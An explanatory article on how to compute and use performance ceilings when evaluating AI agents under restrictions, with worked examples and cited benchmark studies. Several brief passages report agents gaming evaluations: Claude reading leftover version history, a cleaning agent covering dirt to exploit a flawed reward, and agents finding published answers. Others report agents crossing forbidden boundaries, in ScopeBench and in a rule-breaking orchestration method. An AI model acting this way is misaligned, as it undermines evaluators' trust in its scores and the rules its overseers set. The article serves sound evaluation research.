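# Performance ceilings for evaluating AI agents under task constraints

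## What is a performance ceiling, and what does a raw score leave out?

A performance ceiling is the highest expected score that anything could reach on a task within stated limits. Evaluators measure AI agents against it. An agent here is a system that works through a task in steps, repeatedly taking in information, choosing an action and receiving the result. Most current agents consist of a large language model and the software, called a scaffold or harness, that feeds it information and carries out its actions. A test of an agent usually ends in a single number, such as the share of tasks it completed. Readers cannot tell from that number whether any agent could have completed the rest.

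Anthropic's January 2026 engineering guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, defines a task as a single test with fixed inputs and success criteria. Each attempt is a trial, and evaluators run several because models behave differently from one run to the next. A grader (a program, another model or a person) scores the attempt. A trial's trajectory is the full record of what the agent observed, did and produced. A flight-booking agent's trajectory may end with a message that the flight is booked, but the grader checks the database for an actual reservation.

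A trajectory is a record of what an agent did in one attempt at a task. A policy is the rule that determines what the agent does in every situation it could meet. For example, a policy that starts with "open box 3, and if it is empty, open box 7" could produce the trajectory "opened box 3, found the prize." The same policy can produce many trajectories because chance affects what happens in each attempt. A restriction is a limit on what the agent may know, do, spend, say or remember during the task.

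With these words the ceiling has a short definition. Take every policy that obeys the restrictions, work out the average score each would get over all the luck involved, and keep the highest average:

$$C(R) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi_R} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\,[\,S(\tau)\,]$$

Here $R$ is the list of restrictions, $\Pi_R$ is the set of policies that obey it, $\tau$ is a trajectory that policy $\pi$ produces, and $S(\tau)$ is the score of that trajectory. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over randomness, including which version of the task the agent gets.

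### Ten boxes, four openings

Put a prize at random in one of ten closed boxes and let an agent open four. It scores 1 if it finds the prize and 0 if it does not. An empty box gives no clue except that the prize is elsewhere. The first opening therefore succeeds one time in ten. If it fails, nine boxes remain and the second opening has one chance in nine, and so on:

$$\tfrac{1}{10} + \tfrac{9}{10}\cdot\tfrac{1}{9} + \tfrac{8}{10}\cdot\tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{7}{10}\cdot\tfrac{1}{7} = \tfrac{4}{10}$$

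Any policy can open at most four boxes, and each box holds the prize with probability one tenth, so the ceiling is 40% regardless of the order of opening.

Now suppose an agent finds the prize in 36% of a very long series of trials. It fails 64% of the time, but a perfect agent would fail 60% of the time, so it falls only four percentage points short of the 40% ceiling. The agent might, for instance, reopen one box in two out of every five trials, which leaves it three different boxes instead of four in those trials: 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 30% = 36%. That defect is worth fixing, but it is small. An agent that scores 85% on a task with a ceiling of 100% has far more room to improve, although its raw score is more than twice as high.

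Because the ceiling is an expected value, it limits the long-run average but only loosely constrains one short batch of trials. A perfect box-opener's result over 100 trials typically varies by about five percentage points, so 45 finds would be unremarkable. A success rate of 60% over a thousand trials would most likely mean that the agent had escaped a restriction. Anthropic found a case of this kind in its internal tests, where Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the version history left over from earlier trials.

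The ceiling also depends on the choice of score. Evaluators sometimes report the chance that at least one of several trials succeeds, and sometimes the chance that all of them do. With three trials and a new hiding place each time, the same box task has a ceiling of 78.4% on the first measure (1 − 0.6³) and 6.4% on the second (0.4³).

### Which policies count

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) defined two ceilings on an agent's performance. An agent function, or policy, maps everything the agent has perceived so far to its next action. Its value is the utility of the history it produces, averaged over the environments the agent might face. A perfectly rational agent has the highest-value function of all, while a bounded-optimal agent runs the highest-value program that its particular machine can run.

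In tournament chess, a program could in principle search the game to its end and pick the best move every time, but it would lose on time long before it chose a move. A function that always gives the best move on time exists mathematically, but no program for an ordinary computer implements it. For this reason, Russell and Subramanian judge a program against the best program for the same machine.

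In a small example from their paper, an agent can choose among three decision procedures with expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and running times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds. With no deadline, the best it can do is 0.7. A six-second deadline lowers the ceiling to 0.5 because the best procedure no longer finishes in time. An evaluator who still scores the agent against 0.7 counts the 0.2 lost to the deadline as the agent's failure.

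One can also put a restriction in the score instead of in the set of policies. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that must pay for each tool they use. An answer earns its normal score if the total cost stays within the budget and zero if it does not. As long as scores cannot be negative and the agent knows each price beforehand, both methods give the same ceiling, because an agent about to overspend loses nothing by stopping.

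### Ceilings, bounds, references and human baselines

A few lines of arithmetic give the ceiling for the ten boxes. For most tasks that interest evaluators, nobody knows the exact ceiling, so they use other numbers in its place. People often loosely call these numbers "the ceiling", "the oracle" or "the upper bound", though some are above the true ceiling and others are below it.

An upper bound is a number proved to be at or above the ceiling. 100% is a valid upper bound for any success rate, but it is uninformative. The best possible score on an easier version of the task can give a tighter bound. For example, an agent told which half of the row holds the prize can open four of the five boxes in that half and succeed 80% of the time. Since an agent can ignore the hint, the best score with it cannot be lower than the best score without it. So 80% is a valid upper bound for the original task,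 although no agent can reach it without the hint.

An attained reference is a score that some person, program or model has in fact reached. A program that picks a box at random each time, with no memory of its earlier picks, finds the prize in 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, of trials. If whoever set the score kept to the agent's restrictions, the ceiling must be at least that high. A human baseline is an attained reference that comes from people. Suppose volunteers playing by the same rules average 38%. Everything then falls into this order:

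```
100%  ┬  upper bound: no success rate can exceed it
      │
 80%  ┼  upper bound: the best possible score with the hint
      │
      │
 40%  ┼  CEILING
 38%  ┼  human baseline: volunteers under the same rules
 36%  ┼  the agent under test
 34%  ┼  attained reference: the program without memory
      │
  0%  ┴
```

An agent can score above an attained reference, and such a result is not anomalous. When an attained reference and an upper bound are equal, that value is the ceiling. Here the ceiling is 40%, because a program that opens boxes 1 to 4 reaches that score and the argument above shows that no higher score is possible.

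The human baseline can be compared with the agent's ceiling only if the people work under the same constraints as the agent. If the volunteers can pick up a box and hear the prize rattle, they may score 55%, well above the highest score possible for an agent that cannot hear. This happens in practice. In its March 2024 guidelines on testing models, the evaluation group METR lists among the bugs to look for tasks that are harder for the agent because the human testers implicitly used information it could not get.

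*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) simulates a job in which an agent orders stock for an importer over 26 weeks while six hidden conditions, such as demand and port congestion, worsen and recover. The score is total cost, so the ceiling is the lowest expected cost. Deb and Krishnan compare agents with a program that receives the same weekly observations, tracks exact probabilities for each hidden condition and picks the action with the lowest simulated cost. On one version of the task, the program averaged $6,932, Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539, and a simple rule that ignores all the warning signs spent $9,101.

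They accurately call this program "a fair reference rather than an optimum". Its estimates are as good as the evidence allows, but it can order only nothing, four weeks' worth of demand or six weeks' worth, and it never buys the paid reports that the agent may buy. A better policy could well exist. The program is also given the true probabilities with which conditions change, while the agent gets only a description in words, so the two did not work under quite the same restrictions. The limited choice of orders pulls the program's score below the ceiling and the extra knowledge could lift it above, but the size of either effect is unknown. In 33 of 196 runs, a language model finished at a lower cost than the program's average. That doesn't settle whether the program's score is below the ceiling, because a single run can be lucky, as with the boxes.

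The budget study speaks of approaching an "empirical upper bound", a label that can cause the same confusion. The best system that Liu and colleagues tested solved 76.0% of all tasks and 92.6% of the tasks that count as solvable within the same budget. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a solvable share of about 82%. An upper bound needs a proof, but experiments can only show which tasks some system has solved. A count of those tasks is an attained reference. If the 82% is such a count, a stronger system might raise it, and the 92.6% would then fall.

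Counting solvable tasks has a second problem, which works in the opposite direction. A search that can try several routes and keep the best one shows only that a successful trajectory exists. In the ten-box example, the prize is always in one of the boxes, so every task counts as solvable, but the ceiling is still 40%. Whether this affects the 82% depends on how the study counted and on how much luck decides which tool call works. Liu and colleagues stress that tool results are highly random. The reference solutions that Anthropic recommends writing for each task have the same limit. They prove that the task can be passed and that the grader accepts a correct result, but they do not show how often an agent without the answer could succeed.

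### Ceiling effects and the limits of a model

The task ceiling is different from the "ceiling effect", an old testing term for an exam so easy that good and excellent candidates get the same marks. Anthropic calls this effect eval saturation, which happens when an agent passes every solvable task and its score has no room to improve. Even before that point, large gains in ability raise the score only slightly, because only the hardest tasks are left. Anthropic's example is SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, where scores rose from 30% to above 80% in about a year.

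Unlike a task ceiling, a ceiling effect depends on which agents take the test. A task ceiling can still produce a ceiling effect. The box task cannot distinguish between two agents that both play perfectly, so for them it is saturated at 40%. An evaluator who looked only at the raw score would think that agents could still score much higher.

The second phrase is the "upper bound" on a model's capability. Safety evaluators want to know what a model could do with more elicitation, which means getting more out of it through better prompts, better tools or further training. METR's 2024 guidelines aimed for a score that represents what a model could do with a plausible amount of elicitation, without the evaluator having to do all of it. They did so because somebody may steal a model and retrain it, and even where that cannot happen, it is "hard to upper-bound" what users will manage with clever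 prompting.

Under METR's procedure, the evaluator does some basic elicitation and then sorts the remaining failures. The evaluator repairs spurious failures, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions or a refusal that a little training would remove, or simply counts them as successes. For real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, the evaluator tries to fix the problem on practice tasks but counts it as a failure if it recurs on the test. A third group, habits that help on some tasks and hurt on others, may get either treatment. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way and called its recommendations informed guesses. A companion report, METR (2024), used agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to estimate roughly how much modest extra effort improves performance, so that evaluators could leave a suitable safety margin.

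This kind of bound holds the model fixed and varies what surrounds or adjusts it, while the task ceiling holds only the restrictions fixed. Under the same restrictions, an agent's current score is therefore no higher than the score its model could reach with the best elicitation, which is no higher than the ceiling. For example, a model that forgets which boxes it has opened might score 34%, but 40% with a notepad, if the rules allow one. This elicitation raises the model's score by six points without changing the ceiling.

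Evaluators who look only at the raw score can easily confuse a change in the ceiling with a change in elicitation. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published computational results, and later scored 95%. Anthropic attributes part of the gain to repairs to the test and part to a less constraining scaffold, which is a change in elicitation. The original grading rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". The test also included tasks with random results that nobody could reproduce exactly, so the ceiling on those tasks was too low. Anthropic does not say how much of the 53-point gain came from the repairs and how much from the scaffold.

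By early 2026, ceiling effects had begun to undermine capability bounds as well. METR's main measure, the time horizon, is the length of task (in the working time of a skilled person) that a model completes half the time. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that the method needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't, to set lower and upper bounds on its ability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left the upper bound very loose. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with an upper confidence limit of 60. Anthropic had the same problem judging whether Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher. The model had maxed out the tests Anthropic used to rule this out for earlier versions, so the company asked 16 of its own researchers, who said no.

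## Which restrictions must the ceiling share with the agent?

Each ceiling $C(R)$ is calculated for a particular set of restrictions $R$. If the agent worked under different restrictions, the gap between its score and the ceiling reflects both how well it played and how much the restrictions differ. To isolate the agent's performance, an evaluator must hold both to the same restrictions.

Adding a restriction can lower the ceiling or leave it where it was, but it can't raise it. Take a list $R$ and add one more restriction, $r$. Every policy that obeys the longer list also obeys the shorter one, so the set of allowed policies can only shrink:

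$$\Pi_{R+r} \subseteq \Pi_R \quad\Rightarrow\quad C(R+r) \le C(R)$$

Adding a restriction $r$ can't raise the ceiling, because the best policy in a set can't outperform the best policy in a larger set that contains it. If the best policy already obeys $r$, the ceiling doesn't change. For example, banning a box-opening agent from opening box 7 first doesn't lower its ceiling, because the order of opening doesn't matter.

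This holds only while the task and the score stay fixed. If an evaluator takes away internet access and doubles the time limit to compensate, the extra time may raise the ceiling by more than the loss of internet access lowers it.

The argument also applies only to ceilings, and real agents sometimes do better under a restriction. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes a cleaning agent in a small simulated world, where the highest possible true reward is 4. Training on a flawed stand-in for that reward taught the agent to cover dirt instead of removing it, which earned 23 points on the stand-in but a true reward of 0. A second agent, whose training included a constraint against this trick, covered no dirt and reached a true reward of 2. The first agent could also have earned those 2 points, but its training led it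 to cover dirt instead.

### Restriction cost and shortfall

Write $C(\varnothing)$ for the ceiling with the restrictions lifted and $V$ for the agent's expected score. Adding and subtracting $C(R)$ splits the distance between them:

$$C(\varnothing) - V = \underbrace{[\,C(\varnothing) - C(R)\,]}_{\text{restriction cost}} + \underbrace{[\,C(R) - V\,]}_{\text{shortfall}}$$

The restriction loss is how much the restrictions lower a perfect agent's score. The shortfall, known as regret in decision theory and machine learning, is how far the tested agent scores below that perfect agent under the same restrictions. An agent that may open all ten boxes finds the prize 100% of the time. With four openings the ceiling is 40%, and the tested agent scores 36%. It is therefore 64 points below the unrestricted optimum, with 60 points due to the restriction and 4 due to the agent.

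When several restrictions apply, the total reduction in the ceiling is still well defined, but each restriction's share of it depends on which others apply. The program from the earlier example, which picks at random because it can't remember its earlier picks, must use the same probabilities for every pick. Equal probabilities are optimal, so the ceiling for $k$ openings is $1 - 0.9^k$.

| Ceiling | With memory | Without memory |
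|---|---|---|
| Ten openings | 100% | 65.1% |
| Four openings | 40% | 34.4% |

Without memory, a perfect agent scores 34.9 points lower if it has ten openings, but only 5.6 points lower if it has four. A claim that memory adds 5.6 points is therefore incomplete without the number of openings. An agent that scores 34% because it isn't allowed a notepad has almost no shortfall against a ceiling computed under the same rule.

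### Information and memory

Differences in information between the ceiling and the agent are easy to miss because whoever builds a task knows the answer. In *CWE-bench* (2026), an agent has one hour to find and repair security flaws in a software repository. The instructions don't name the flaws or give their number, and the environment blocks internet access. The agent passes if the known exploits stop working and the software's own tests still succeed. A developer given the list of flaws might pass far more often in the same hour, but would be doing an easier task.

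Human reference scores have the same problem when the people know more than the agent, as the volunteers who heard the prize rattle did. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper on its time-horizon measure, reports evidence that an agent's horizon can differ by a large factor depending on which group of people supplies the reference.

Feedback during the run counts as information too. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models submit up to 999 answers per attempt on five benchmarks. The models learned either whether each answer was correct or only that it had been received. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, resubmitting added 25.2 points with the correctness signal and 9.3 without it. Using the first result as the ceiling for an agent without the signal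 would wrongly attribute much of that difference to the agent's ability.

Their scoring rule also affects the ceiling. A run got credit if any of its submissions was correct, so an agent that knew nothing could pass a multiple-choice question by submitting every option. This makes the ceiling on such a question an uninformative 100%. McFadyen and colleagues left multiple-choice questions out of their version of the exam. For the runs without feedback, they also tried counting only the first or the last submission, which lowered success rates on most benchmarks.

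Memory limits in practice are usually less drastic than total forgetting. Once a run in this study exceeded 130,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), the scaffold replaced the earlier turns with a summary the model had written. A reference program that keeps the full history works under a lighter restriction than the agent does. The limit on length is a restriction, but if the summary omits the crucial detail, that is the agent's own mistake.

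### Tools, steps and time

The scaffold determines which tools a model has, so it could be treated as part of the agent or as one of the restrictions. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, with some models tested on more than one scaffold. A scaffold built for the task beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on the hard version of CORE-Bench and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified.

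Whether that loss lowers the ceiling depends on who chose the scaffold. If the evaluator imposed it, whatever its tools make impossible belongs to $R$ and lowers the ceiling for every model. A clumsy prompt doesn't count, since it rules out no action. If the developer chose the scaffold, a missing tool is part of the agent's shortfall, because the developer could have used a better scaffold. An evaluator has to decide whether the scaffold is part of the agent before computing anything.

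Some restrictions are accidental. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents had met a barrier, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks. If nobody could have opened the file, the ceiling on that task may be zero. The 40% figure doesn't measure how often barriers made a task impossible, since an agent can hit a barrier and then fail for another reason. Differences between the agent's conditions and those used to set the ceiling can also favour the agent. In eight cases on AssistantBench, which tests web research, agents found the correct answers published online. A ceiling based on honest research doesn't apply to those runs.

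Step limits are easier to state, but they still complicate measuring the shortfall. The cleaning agent that earned 2 of 4 points had 40 steps per episode. Its shortfall is 2 points only if some route removes all the dirt within 40 steps. If none does, part of the loss is restriction cost. The world is small enough that a computer could search the routes to find out.

Evaluators also set limits in different units. McFadyen and colleagues estimated from their own runs that a common limit of 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro, a software-repair benchmark, corresponds to about 16 million tokens, and that a 3.3-hour limit on TerminalBench, which tests work at a computer's command line, corresponds to about 7.3 million. These conversions hold for the models in the study. Faster hardware lets an agent process more tokens in the same time, so a time limit on the ceiling matches a token limit on the agent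 only for a given machine and model.

### Budgets turn the ceiling into a curve

When the restriction is a budget of tokens or money, the evaluator can set it to any amount $b$, and the ceiling becomes a function $C(b)$. $C(b)$ never falls as $b$ grows, because a policy may leave part of its budget unused. In the box task with $k$ openings, the ceiling is $C(k) = k/10$, up to ten openings.

Each agent has its own curve, at or below the ceiling's, and it can fall as the allowance grows. In 21 of the 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark where Kapoor and colleagues compared effort settings, more reasoning gave equal or lower accuracy. A perfect agent would ignore the extra allowance when it didn't help, but real models change their behaviour when given more.

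The most common way to reduce a curve to one number is to fix the budget and report the score. This works well if the curve flattens early, because the exact budget then hardly matters. Evaluators can instead fix a score and report the smallest budget that reaches it. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, o4-mini and GPT-5 both scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much. This measure is undefined for an agent that never reaches the target score. Some evaluators raise the budget until the score levels off and report the plateau. If the curve never flattens, the remaining options are to report the slope (how many points each doubling or tenfold increase in budget adds) or the whole curve.

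This problem affects current agents. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where several of McFadyen's co-authors work, reran models with very large budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* treats a model's score as a lower bound on what it can do if the score is still rising with budget. About 8% of AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. For frontier models, the length of task completed 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Earlier work by AISI and the security firm Irregular had found that recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

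A fixed token budget restricts long tasks more than short ones. In the cybersecurity and software tasks that AISI examined, the fewest tokens any agent needed grew roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. The ceiling below 30 million may still be above zero, since a more efficient agent might succeed.

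McFadyen and colleagues report the gains from exceeding the budgets that evaluators typically use, averaged over six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The last column below is each gain divided by the number of tenfold increases in the budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget → larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1M → 10M | 11.7 | 11.7 |
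| TerminalBench | 7.3M → 10M | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64K → 5M | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16M → 30M | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16K → 10M | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that the two software benchmarks have little headroom beyond typical budgets. That looks right for SWE-Bench Pro, but TerminalBench seems to have more. Its budget grew by a factor of only 1.4, and at the same pace a tenfold increase would add about nine points. Their own test of the slope also found that all six models were still improving at the 10-million limit. The averages are rough. FrontierMath had only 12 problems in this study, and its gain varied by about 11 points from model to model.

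AISI reports on its web page that TerminalBench scores keep rising even at ten times the token budget of typical public evaluations. The gain of 1.3 points seems to conflict with this because it is measured only from the high end of published TerminalBench budgets, which range from about 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens. Ten times the low end is roughly the 10 million tokens that McFadyen and colleagues tested.

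All these numbers are attained scores. The researchers also measured them partway through long runs, so the score at 1 million tokens comes from an agent that could use many more. The ceiling at 1 million includes policies that plan for exactly that limit, and a model that knew its limit might have worked differently.

For each benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues plot agents' accuracy against their cost in dollars and draw the frontier, which is the best accuracy any tested agent reached at each cost. The most expensive run was on the frontier in only one of nine benchmarks. The frontier gives a score that a tested agent has reached for every budget, so it is a much fairer standard for a cheap agent than the top score on the leaderboard.

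But a frontier with straight lines between agents matches a budget that applies on average. Each line represents sending some tasks to one agent and the rest to another, so individual tasks may exceed the budget. In the ten-box example, the ceiling is 40% if every trial allows at most four openings. If the limit is instead an average of four openings per trial, the ceiling is 72.7%, almost 33 points higher. A full search that stops at the prize always succeeds and takes 5.5 openings on average, so an agent can reach this ceiling by running this search in 4/5.5 of the trials and skipping the others.

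It also matters whether the ceiling is measured in dollars or tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in one of eight benchmarks by dollar cost and in three by token count. A ceiling in dollars also needs a date because prices change. The price of o3, for example, has fallen by 80% since its release.

### Forbidden actions

Rules about what an agent must not do shrink the set of policies available to it, as any other restriction does. Yet evaluators often compare an agent that follows such rules with a score obtained without them, even though they would never compare an agent allowed four openings with one allowed ten.

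*ScopeBench* (2026) is an extreme case. It gives agents security tasks that cannot be completed without crossing a stated boundary, so the ceiling for an agent that obeys is zero. An agent that scores 0% by staying inside the boundary has no shortfall, and every success is evidence of a violation. *ScopeBench* therefore uses the pass rate as a lower bound on the violation rate, whereas an ordinary leaderboard would rank the agent with the highest pass rate first.

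Milder mismatches between the ceiling's restrictions and the agent's are harder to spot. *Safe and Policy-Compliant Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI* (2026) measures each method's "utility retention", which is its total utility as a percentage of the unconstrained best. In one business scenario, a method that ignored the rules broke them in 23.4% of its joint actions and retained 100% of the utility. A greedy method with 8.2% violations retained 98.7%. If the rules forbid the most profitable actions, a method with no violations can't reach 100% however well it works, so it is penalized for following the rules. Dividing by the best result possible within the rules would remove that penalty.

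Finding the best lawful result is the hard part. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, trained agents to play Craftax, a survival game, under rules such as a ban on killing harmless animals. One of their methods looks for the highest expected game reward subject to a limit $d$ on the expected number of violations:

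$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[R_{\text{ext}}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[C_\tau] \le d$$

Here $R_{\text{ext}}$ is the game reward and $C_\tau$ is the number of violations in an episode. An exact solution would give the ceiling under the rule, but training only approximates it.

How much a rule lowers the ceiling depends on the alternatives it leaves. An agent that may not kill animals for food can farm instead, so it can still follow a good policy. A limit of eight units of wood is below what the unconstrained agent usually harvests, so that agent has to change how it plays. Even then, the ceiling falls only if no policy within the limit performs equally well.

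Singh and colleagues define the "cost of ethics" as the unconstrained agent's average reward minus the constrained agent's. This differs from the restriction cost, because both agents may be imperfect. If their shortfalls are $f_0$ and $f_R$, then

$$\text{measured cost} = \text{restriction cost} + f_R - f_0$$

The measured drop in score matches the drop in the ceiling only if training falls equally short with and without the restriction. The measured drop can even be negative, although a restriction can never raise the ceiling. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) reports that a language-model agent in one text-adventure game from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark averaged 54.0 points without restrictions and 55.5 under oversight that cut its violation rate from 21.5% to 12.7%. With only ten runs each and a spread of more than seven points, the difference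 is well within noise. Like the Craftax scores from trained agents, these scores from a prompted model are attained scores rather than ceilings, so they can't establish that following the restrictions leaves the best possible score unchanged.

A rule's wording matters as much as a budget's. A limit of one violation on average lets an agent offset a bad episode with several clean ones, but a limit of one in every episode does not. The second rule allows fewer policies, so its ceiling can't be higher. Singh and colleagues compared methods with similar average reward. In the worst tenth of episodes, the method trained on the per-episode limit averaged 1.04 violations, compared with 1.14 for the method that enforced the limit on average and 2.20 for one that only weighed violations against reward.

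### What about absolute results?

For deciding whether to use an agent at all, the right number is its absolute result, not its score relative to a ceiling. A customer without a flight booking gains nothing from learning that no agent could have made it under the same rules. If two products work under different restrictions, the customer should compare what they deliver, including any harm.

The other comparisons help people who can change the agent or the rules. A developer deciding whether to improve the agent needs the shortfall, which shows that improvement could add at most 4 points in the box task. Whoever sets the rules needs the restriction cost. With six more openings, a perfect agent would score 60 more points, and the rule-setter can weigh that gain against the downsides of allowing them. For a safety rule, the rule-setter can weigh the restriction cost against the harm the rule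 prevents.

Benchmark scores are also less absolute than they look. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real paid work, which tends to involve other people and goals that no program can score. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give a zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. A customer who cares about results would want to know which of these happened.

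## How is a ceiling computed when the task can be solved exactly?

The ten-box ceiling took one line of arithmetic because every order of opening was equally good. In most tasks the agent's choices affect its score, so the evaluator has to find the best policy before computing the ceiling. How much work that takes depends on what the agent can foresee. If every action has a known result, the best policy is a fixed list of actions. If results depend on chance, the policy has to specify an action for each possible result. If the agent can't see part of the situation, the policy also has to account for what the agent's observations indicate about it.

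### Enumeration and shortest paths

Suppose a courier must visit several addresses and knows all the travel times. An evaluator can list every order of visits, remove those that break a rule and keep the fastest. *CRAFT* (2026), which presents a route planner that relies on language models, computes its reference this way, using a program that tries every permitted order of stops and returns the best. On the route-planning queries, the planner's correct routes were on average within 2.21% of the optimum, whichever language model it used. That average excludes incorrect routes, so it doesn't measure how often the planner succeeded.

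Eight stops can be visited in 40,320 orders, and fifteen in more than 1.3 trillion. When the task is only to get from one place to another, a shortest-path search avoids checking most of the possible routes. Dijkstra's algorithm extends routes outward from the start, always continuing from the nearest place it hasn't yet processed, and keeps only the shortest route to each place. It can discard longer routes to the same place because the options from there are the same. A street grid ten blocks by ten has 184,756 direct routes between opposite corners but only 121 crossings. *GridRoute* (2025) compares language models' routes with Dijkstra's on grids with obstacles, and reports the share of the models' feasible routes that are as short as possible.

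The same search works for any cost that adds up from step to step. In *CostBench* (2025), agents plan the cheapest sequence of tool calls. One example has four steps, A to D, which an agent can take one at a time or combine in part, such as by using a single tool for both B and C. The cheapest sequence is a shortest path if each stage of progress is treated as a place and each call's price as a distance.

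### Backward induction

Suppose an agent can roll a die up to three times, stopping whenever it likes, and its score is the number on its last roll. No fixed list of actions is best, because whether to stop depends on the roll: a good policy stops on a 6 and continues after a 1. The ceiling is calculated backward from the last roll. A third roll scores 3.5 on average, so after the second roll the agent should keep a 4, 5 or 6 and otherwise roll again. Taking the second roll therefore gives an expected score of ½ × 5 + ½ × 3.5 = 4.25. This means the agent should keep only a 5 or a 6 on the first roll, which gives the whole game an expected score of ⅓ × 5.5 + ⅔ × 4.25 ≈ 4.67. This is the ceiling, and the calculation also gives the policy that reaches it.

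The method is called backward induction, and the Bellman equation states it in general:

$$V_t(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s') \,\Big]$$

The value $V$ of state $s$ at step $t$ is the most total reward an agent can expect from that point on. For each action, the evaluator adds the immediate reward to the average value of the states that may follow, weighted by their probabilities, and $V$ is the largest of these sums. After the last step, $V$ is zero, so the evaluator computes the last step first and works backward. The value at the start is the ceiling. This kind of task, where the agent always sees the state and the state contains everything relevant to the future, is a Markov decision process.

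Restrictions are easy to add to the equation. The time limit sets the number of steps, the maximum is taken only over allowed actions, and the agent's state includes any budget it has left.

*Prophet Inequalities under Local Differential Privacy* (2026) summarises the theory of stopping problems like the dice game, in which thresholds computed backward give the best possible rule. That theory compares the rule with a "prophet" who knows every value before choosing. In the dice game, a prophet would average 4.96, which is 0.29 more than the best rule. No skill at playing dice can close this gap, because it comes from the restriction that the player can't see future rolls.

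### When the agent can't see the whole state

If the agent can't see part of the state, running the same calculation on the true state gives a prophet's score, which relies on information the agent lacks. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) explains why this is a problem for agents that must decide whether to check a stored memory before relying on it. Two versions of a task, one with a critical change and one without, look identical until the agent makes its first check, so any policy that uses only the agent's information must start the same way on both. Grading that first move against the hidden truth would count unavoidable uncertainty as a bad decision, so the paper computes its optimum from the information the agent has.

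The tool for doing so is the belief state, a list of probabilities for everything the hidden state might be, given what the agent has observed so far. *Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming* (2025) gives the rule for updating a belief $b$ after action $a$ and observation $o$:

$$b'(s') \propto Z(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

The sum predicts where the hidden state may have moved, and $Z$ weights each possibility by how likely it was to produce the observation. The results then need rescaling to add up to 1. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) explains that the belief contains everything from the history that an optimal decision needs. The agent always knows its own belief, so the evaluator can replace $s$ with $b$ in the Bellman equation and work backward as before.

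Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. The agent can run up to three tests, each of which points to the correct door 80% of the time, with independent errors. Choosing the correct door earns a reward of 1, and each test subtracts 0.05. Each result multiplies the odds of the door it points to by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and opposite results cancel out, so the agent's belief depends only on how many more results favour one door than the other. A lead of one gives the favoured door an 80% probability of having the prize, a lead of two gives 94.1%, and a lead of three gives 98.5%.

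| Tests used | Lead | Choose now | Test again | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.985 | – | choose |
| 3 | 1 | 0.80 | – | choose |
| 2 | 2 | 0.941 | 0.891 | choose |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | test |
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | test |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.78 | test |

The values don't include the deductions for tests already run, which the agent can't recover. In the row with one test used, a second result agrees with the first with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which leads to a state worth 0.941. Otherwise the agent is back at even odds with one test left, worth 0.75. Testing again is worth 0.68 × 0.941 + 0.32 × 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.83, slightly better than choosing at once.

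The best policy tests twice and runs a third test only if the first two disagree. It picks the right door 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.8 = 89.6% of the time and uses 2.32 tests on average, so it is worth 0.896 − 2.32 × 0.05 = 0.78.

Enumerating every policy would give the same answer with far more work. With no tests left, there are two policies, left and right. Each extra test keeps those two and adds a policy for every pairing of follow-up policies with the two possible results. That makes 6 policies with one test, 38 with two, and 1,446 with three. With five tests there are more than four trillion, while the backward table grows from six rows to twelve. Policies that choose at random don't need a separate check, because their scores are averages of the scores of these policies.

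Changing the limits changes the ceiling:

| What the agent may do | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| No tests | 0.50 |
| One test | 0.75 |
| Two tests | 0.75 |
| Three tests | 0.78 |
| Any number of tests | 0.794 |
| See the prize | 1.00 |

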